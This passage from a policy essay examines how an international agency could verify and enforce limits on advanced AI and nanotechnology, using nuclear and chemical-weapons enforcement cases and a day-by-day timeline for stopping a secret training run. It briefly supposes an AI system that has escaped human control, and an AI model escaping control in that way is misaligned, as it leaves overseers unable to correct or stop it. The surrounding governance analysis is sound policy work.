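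Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country control. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is some evidence that the transition will not be slow, though not that it will be sudden. Mazarr would also hide and disperse parts of the AI industry to protect them, which is a more immediate problem for an agency because its inspectors could not count chips they could not find. Governments should therefore focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems, and leave large data centres where inspectors can see them.

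For nanotechnology, the most ambitious defence is Drexler's active shield, a population of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy hostile replicators. To succeed, it would have to destroy them faster than they multiplied. If replicators copy themselves in an average time τ and the shield destroys a fraction k of them per unit of time, their mass after a time t is

M = M₀ e^((1/τ − k)t)

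which shrinks only if k is greater than 1/τ. Against the fastest replicator in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which copies itself in 100 seconds, the shield would have to find and destroy each machine within 100 seconds on average. A delay of ten minutes would let the replicators multiply about 400 times. The defenders would therefore have to be almost everywhere in advance, and act without asking anyone.

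That makes Joy's fear that a shield could turn on the biosphere harder to dismiss. Random errors would matter little, since losing one bacterium in a trillion would not harm the biosphere. But if the machines misidentified a common soil bacterium as a replicator, they would all make the same error at once. Designers could limit the damage by building the machines in factories, without the ability to copy themselves, but a fast outbreak might then overwhelm them. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea of a shield "seemingly suicidal" and described an alternative as "in its own way, insane". Joy also doubted that anyone could build a shield in time.

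A shield could also upset deterrence between states, because its owner could release replicators abroad with less fear of retaliation. Missile defence has long drawn a similar objection. If anyone builds a shield, it should protect every country, and its design should be open to inspectors from all of them. There are no replicators yet for a shield to stop, and in 2004 the Foresight Institute called the fear of grey goo "overactive".

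### Who cannot be deterred

Threats of punishment have little effect on people who want to die or who expect the world to end. Fearon observes that if AI let anyone make and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Even if only one person in 100 million were willing, there would be 80 such people. Replicators would be even worse, if they were possible. Drexler, quoted by Howard, wrote that destroying life with them would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements", whereas a nuclear war needs a lot of rare material and special equipment.

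Even so, the law can affect such groups indirectly, as it did when fear of a police raid made Aum Shinrikyo rush its production of sarin. Groups like Aum also need suppliers, bankers and landlords, most of whom have something to lose. Governments that shelter such groups have even more to lose, so threats can deter them in the usual way.

Weak states pose a different problem because they may be too eager to acquire deterrents of their own. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any government has tried to build a biological weapon able to threaten human survival, but warns that the logic of mutual destruction could lead a government to try. A government that feared domination by another country's AI might see such a weapon as its last protection.

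Threats cannot directly prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have one, but they can make companies more careful, which is the purpose of strict liability and licence conditions. Societies also have to be able to recover from the accidents that still happen. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI to pull ahead later, which gives governments a selfish reason to prepare. Nobody knows whether threats would affect an AI system that had escaped human control.

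### What an agency adds

States can threaten one another without an agency, but they have to rely on their own spies, whose reports other governments may not believe. MIRI points out that MAIM is circular, because a state can't make a credible threat until it can see inside its rival's projects, and the rival won't let it look until the threat is credible. An agency avoids this if members accept inspections when they join. Its inspections would raise the chance of detecting a breach and reduce false accusations. A registry of AI incidents would also help a victim tell an accident from an attack.

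An inspection that finds nothing is as valuable as one that finds a breach. A government might plan to strike if it thought there was a 20% chance that its rival was close to superintelligence. If inspectors it trusts would detect 80% of such projects, and they visit and find nothing, the government's estimate should fall from 20% to about 5%. It then has good reason to wait.

The agency could also set red lines that are easier to see. MIRI recommends drawing them early, around the making of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power in data centres, although it accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Inspectors can tell whether a country has crossed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the country approaches it gradually. In another chapter of the collection edited at RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies give military AI distinct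 hardware or safety protocols, so that others can distinguish it from civilian systems. That would help with weapons but would not reveal a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence.

The probability that a breach draws a response, r, is the hardest number for an agency to raise. If three states would each respond with probability 0.3, and decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would be 66%. In practice, each may wait for the others to take on the burden. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on modest penalties that begin automatically when the board finds a breach. They would give up some freedom to overlook an ally's offence, but this would make their threats more credible.

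Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will not accept verification until the threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to. That may be true of the United States and China, whose talks have so far produced no limits on development. But sabotage before inspections began would make both countries more secretive and the inspectors' work harder. It would be safer for the two governments to begin by agreeing not to sabotage declared and inspected data centres, which would give both a reason to allow inspections.

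Molecular manufacturing leaves less room for error, because a state that was far ahead by the time inspectors confirmed a breach might no longer fear any penalty. Deterrence would have to apply as soon as a laboratory tried to build a machine that could make working parts for another machine. Governments could agree on penalties for such attempts now, while none of them expects to be the first penalized.

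## What happens after a breach is found

Penalties deter only if someone imposes them. Chesterman calls the difficulty of enforcing compliance the biggest hurdle for international law. Neither AI nor nanotechnology has a treaty to enforce, so the best evidence comes from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### From a finding to a penalty

An AI agency would probably start from the IAEA's procedure, in which a case goes from the inspectors to the IAEA's board and then to the UN Security Council. A determined state or its friends can obstruct every step.

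| Step | Who decides | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical finding | Inspectors, who report to the board through the agency's head | The state refuses access, or the evidence has an innocent explanation |
| Demand for correction | The board | The state cooperates just enough to gain time |
| Vote on non-compliance | The board, by simple majority | Members protect an ally or fear that a vote will end negotiations |
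| Referral to the Security Council | The board | Members delay it, even after finding a breach |
| Sanctions | The council, with nine of its 15 votes and no veto | A veto by the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France |
| Carrying out the sanctions | Every UN member | Governments ignore them, or nobody monitors them |
| Force | The council, under the same voting rule | A veto, although states sometimes attack without permission |

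Under the IAEA's Statute, the board "shall report" a breach to the UN Security Council, but boards have decided for themselves when to do so. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, because a state that is still negotiating may correct the breach. But a secret AI training run might finish before negotiations did.

### Iraq: a real programme, then an imaginary one

Throughout the 1980s, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and gave inspectors very wide access. They soon found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach that July. In September, Iraqi officials kept a team of inspectors who would not hand back documents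 about the programme in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors kept the papers, and over the next few years they dismantled what they had found.

Few agencies will ever have as much power over a state as the UN weapons inspectors had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq's army had just been beaten, and the country was already under sanctions the UN Security Council had imposed in 1990 for the invasion of Kuwait. Those sanctions lasted until 2003 and did great harm to ordinary Iraqis.

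By then the United States was accusing Iraq of restarting its programmes. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described mobile germ laboratories to the council. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain could not win the council's support for a war, and invaded on 20 March without it. American search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The story of the mobile laboratories came from an Iraqi defector who later admitted inventing it, though Hughes calls it a fabrication by the Bush administration. An agency that rewards informants should guard against false reports like the defector's.

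Hughes argues that the UN's inability to force Iraq to cooperate helped the Bush administration justify the invasion. Hughes is right about the politics, but more UN power would not have solved the problem in 2003, because Iraq had no weapons left to surrender. The inspectors' findings were correct, but the governments that wanted a war did not accept them.

### North Korea: leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United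 States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was lawful.

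The IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. It tightened them several times, yet North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions remained in force, but the council no longer had its own experts to report who was breaking them.

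The 1994 agreement with North Korea slowed its nuclear weapons programme more than any later penalty did, even though it rewarded a state that had broken the rules. Sanctions came after North Korea already had the weapons it wanted and could only make the country poorer.

### Syria: disarmament under threat

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with Washington on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously on 27 September. By June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

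Syria's chemical disarmament is the best example of a threat of force helping inspectors. But pressure from an ally also helped, and Syria had not declared everything. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, blamed the government for several of these attacks. Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the team's renewal. The United States struck a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck other sites with Britain and France in 2018, both times without the council's approval.

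The convention's members got around part of the deadlock with two votes that did not need the council's approval. In June 2018 they let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The votes did not disarm Syria, and inspectors got much better cooperation only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

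### Iran: the deal and the restored sanctions

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and intrusive inspections, and the council lifted the sanctions. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, notes that most limits were to last 10 or 15 years, and that Iran could make no highly enriched uranium until after 2030. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. An enforcement system has to bind the accusing states as well as the accused state, because a state gains little by complying if its accusers can abandon the agreement anyway.

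The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a clause known as "snapback". If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they had offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the United Nations record shows four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese attempt to gain six more months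 failed a week later, though Pakistan's delegate argued at the meeting that diplomacy needed the time. Six earlier UN resolutions came back into force on 27 September. They require Iran to stop enriching uranium, according to a US statement published by Iran Watch.

The legal process finished on schedule, but Russia refused to recognise the result. RFE/RL (2025) reports that its delegate told the council there had been no snapback and would be none. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst quoted in the same article, said he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could set up a new panel of experts to help enforce the sanctions. The dispute continued into 2026, when Russia and China objected even to a council meeting about the sanctions committee, according to a later United Nations record. A reversed vote can therefore formally restore a penalty without making a hostile great power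 apply it.

### Iran: the strikes and the war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Kimball judges that the strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants but left Iran with its expertise and about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran also stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites.

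The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while Iran and the United States were negotiating. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes how Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April and how the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions, and negotiators had 60 days to reach a final deal. Fighting resumed two weeks later. *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reports that by 11 July Trump was calling the ceasefire over, though he said talks would continue. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026)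 later recorded that there were no talks on ending the conflict.

During this war, on 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. This took a second resolution, passed 15 months after the first, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. Russia and China could still veto any new penalty. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility".

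The best evidence that the strikes worked is that Iran's known plants seem to be idle. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in October 2026 that there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair them, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But the IAEA knows much less than it did before the strikes. In November the United States and three European governments said that inspectors had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had said that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats stopped.

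Neither side had given way by December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that the US Navy had turned back or redirected 163 ships in its blockade, while Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers. Trump said he no longer needed a deal. The strikes probably delayed an Iranian bomb, as their supporters hoped, but they also left 440 kilograms of material that nobody outside Iran can account for. Kimball expects the attacks to strengthen Iranians who think that only a nuclear weapon can protect the country.

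### Delay, vetoes and exit

These cases show that the Security Council can act quickly.

| Case | Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Referral, February 2003 | Broad sanctions, October 2006 | 44 months |
| North Korea | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | The same sanctions | 5 days |
| Iran | Finding of a breach, September 2005 | First sanctions, December 2006 | 15 months |
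| Iran | European complaint, 28 August 2025 | Restored sanctions, 27 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Syria | Sarin attack, 21 August 2013 | Order to disarm, 27 September 2013 | 37 days |

The Security Council took 44 months to respond after North Korea was referred to it, but only five days to respond after the country tested a nuclear bomb. The delay came from disagreement among the permanent members, not from procedure, and it lasted until the test made the danger impossible to dispute. An AI agency can't wait for a similar demonstration. Its reports would have to persuade governments before a dangerous model existed, using evidence such as training logs, which are less striking than a nuclear explosion.

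An AI treaty also needs stricter rules on withdrawal. With the three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could announce its departure, start a large training run the same day and be free of its obligations at about the time the model was ready. An AI treaty should require at least a year's notice, with inspectors in place throughout. A departing state should remain answerable for earlier breaches and have to return any chips or equipment it received as a member. A state could still walk out, as North Korea did, but it would do so openly and others would have more time to respond.

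### Penalties that need no council vote

The agency's members can agree to penalise one another without involving the Security Council. The mildest penalty is to suspend a state's rights in the agency. When Syria lost its vote in the OPCW, it lost little of value. Suspension would matter more if members of an AI agency also received access to advanced models and help in defending their power grids and hospitals. The agency should keep supplying urgent security repairs to a suspended state, since an attack on the state's hospitals would hurt people who had no part in the breach.

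A chip cut-off would do more damage to a state's AI programme. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had certified as compliant. Only a few supplier countries would have to take part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore a cut-off for long.

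Belfield acknowledges that this plan would encourage smuggling and the development of more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a system that lets some states have what others may not. The main enforcement problem is timing. A developer that already has its chips can finish the model it is training, so cutting off its supply punishes that breach by making another one harder.

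Public blacklisting costs the agency almost nothing and can begin as soon as it has a finding. It works best where private firms respond to it, as banks do to the Financial Action Task Force's lists. Cloud companies and insurers might drop a blacklisted developer, but a government that funds its own project has less reason to care.

All these penalties would be more credible if they began automatically. Hughes points to agreements on copyrights and patents, under which countries face sanctions if they don't act against domestic firms that break the rules. The World Trade Organization also uses a reversed vote, under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body lacked the judges to hear cases, although losing countries could still appeal to it.

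Opponents who cannot stop a penalty will try to remove the people who carry it out. Russia did much the same when it vetoed the renewal of mandates for the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea and the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. A treaty with automatic penalties should therefore fund its monitors several years in advance and keep them in office until members agree on successors.

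The penalties should also start small. Chesterman argues that fewer states would adhere to stricter laws or join stronger institutions. If the first automatic penalty were a total trade ban, the states that most needed watching would never join. A pause in chip deliveries could begin when the board finds a breach, become stricter each month and end once inspectors confirm that the breach has stopped. A majority of the board, excluding the accused state, could vote to lift it early.

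### When the violator is a great power

Any permanent member of the Security Council, such as Russia, China or the United States, could veto sanctions or force against itself. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain only when the council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey an International Court of Justice ruling in favour of Nicaragua.

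Other governments can still respond. In March 2018 a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned with a military nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury and nearly died. Britain blamed Russia, the OPCW confirmed which chemical was used, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2023 the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to its Executive Council. These penalties were real but small for a country that was by then fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine.

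A breach by a leading AI power would be harder to punish. The United States designs most of the best chips and supplies many of the leading models, so allies that cut it off would lose their own supply. They also rely on American military protection. China is already under American chip controls, so a threat to cut it off would take away less than it would from a country with full access. Belfield thinks a way to earn relief from those controls would be better than no way at all, and this may be the strongest incentive anyone can offer China.

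What happens after a breach depends largely on who broke the rules. If an American company secretly exceeded a limit, the US government could stop it under American law, and would have good reason to if it wanted China to keep its side of the agreement. If the US government itself ordered the work, the agency could do little more than publish its finding. General treaty law would then entitle China to suspend its own obligations. The threat of suspension is the only one comparable in scale to such a breach, but carrying it out would restart the race between the two countries.

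If one of the two leading powers is found in breach, the treaty could at least slow the other's response. It could let the other power suspend its own limits only after 60 days, with inspectors remaining in both countries. The government that was caught would have time to stop, and the other would not have to choose at once between accepting the breach and copying it. This arrangement would not restrain a government that had decided to win whatever the consequences.

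### Hughes's case for force

In 2007, Hughes argued for stronger enforcement than any of this. He wrote that global agencies for dangerous technologies need triggers for compelling penalties, "from economic sanctions to military force". He compared this to an agreement under which states would let in investigators of genocide and the Security Council would act to stop it. He acknowledged that the UN had failed to do this in Sudan's Darfur region, and that its members had shown little willingness to create a supranational force.

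There is a case for keeping military force as an option. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons through years of sanctions, while Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons within a year of being threatened with airstrikes. If a technology could kill everyone, it seems reckless to rule out in advance the only measure that physically stops a project.

The law is one obstacle to using force after a breach. The UN Charter forbids states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. It also overrides other treaties, so an agency's board could not make a war lawful by finding a breach. Chesterman thinks an AI emergency could be grave enough to justify council action, but the council would still have to vote.

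Mistakes are a greater problem when a finding triggers the response automatically. If a mistaken finding led to a chip embargo, the agency could lift the embargo and pay compensation, but it could not undo an invasion like that of Iraq, which rested largely on false claims about weapons. Force would also be unusable against most of the states that matter, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

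Hughes's own account of the technology also weakens his case. He observed that dangerous nanotechnology research could take place in very small facilities and that the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant for AI, so an air force might not know where to aim. Frontier AI has since turned out to need enormous buildings, which makes bombing more practical than he expected, but a copy of a finished model can survive elsewhere.

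If finding a breach could lead to an attack, inspected states would see every inspector as a possible scout. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing the country, and Iran has since treated inspections as part of the war. Even if the timing was a coincidence, other states will have noticed it. The new agency's treaty should leave force to the Security Council and the law of self-defence, and forbid anyone to use inspection data to choose targets, though it could not guarantee that governments would obey.

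### An undeclared training run, day by day

Suppose a developer in a member state secretly trains a model on 2,900 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. In 100 days the chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The run passes that level on day 10. On day 30, power readings no longer match the state's declaration.

The agency gives the state three days to explain. The explanation is unsatisfactory, so on day 34 the agency gives notice of a challenge inspection. Under the time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the visit could last until day 43. The inspectors issue a preliminary finding on day 45, and the board votes on day 52.

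A measure that takes effect L days after the alarm is in time only if the alarm comes before day 100 − L.

| Measure | Days after the alarm (L) | Takes effect | Latest useful alarm | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator orders a halt | 16 | Day 46 | Day 84 | Stops it, if the government enforces the order |
| Members stop sending chips, suspend the state's rights and blacklist the developer | 22 | Day 52 | Day 78 | None directly |
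| Security Council imposes sanctions, as fast as in October 2006 | 27 | Day 57 | Day 73 | None directly, and a veto would prevent them |
| Chips stop because the agency refuses to renew a two-week licence | Up to 30 | Day 60 | Day 70 | Stops it |
| Sanctions return under a 30-day snapback | 52 | Day 82 | Day 48 | None directly |

Only a halt order and self-limiting chips would stop the computation. Belfield lists remote enforcement as a feature that could be built into future chips, but such chips would not be common until the 2030s. For now, the agency would depend on the regulator in the state concerned to stop it. Sanctions might persuade a reluctant government to use its regulator, but if they returned on day 82, they would have only 18 days to work.

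A regulator could save time by ordering a pause when the developer's explanation failed on day 33, without waiting for the inspectors. A pause of about two weeks at that point would do little harm to an honest developer, and the agency could compensate it. Pausing after every alarm would be too disruptive, because most alarms are false.

Stopping the run on day 46 would still leave a model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the limit. The halt order would have to cover the saved parameters as well as the chips. Inspectors could seal the storage and watch the developer erase it, but they could never be certain that nobody had copied the parameters.

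Stopping a training run in time is much harder if the government is the violator. It would ignore the halt order, and none of the other measures available today could end the run by day 100. Other states could offer it something in return for stopping, or threaten penalties that would last long after the model was finished. A 12-day run, long enough for a thousand chips at full speed to reach the MIRI limit, would end before inspectors had completed a single visit. The agency could then only try to limit how the developer used the model.

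### If the breach is a nanoweapons laboratory

An agency could spend months investigating a nanotechnology laboratory without much risk, because today's experiments are so far from a working fabricator. If inspectors found a group secretly trying to build a machine that could make parts for another machine, they could seal its microscopes and vacuum chambers, take its notebooks into safekeeping and interview the staff while the board considered the case. Chip controls would make little difference, and a trade ban on such common laboratory equipment would mostly hurt other scientists.

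All of that would change if the laboratory already had a factory that could copy itself. If output doubled every week, it would grow almost ninefold in the 22 days between the alarm and the board's vote, and about 170-fold in the 52 days before a snapback took effect.

Governments would be strongly tempted to bomb an unlicensed nanofactory. They might destroy it if it were the only one and they knew where it was, but a machine that fits on a desk could have copies in other buildings, and its design would survive as a file. Acting before the machine is first copied would be much safer. The nanotechnology rulebook should therefore let inspectors seal any unlicensed fabricator on the day they find it, and let the board decide afterwards whether to keep the seal.
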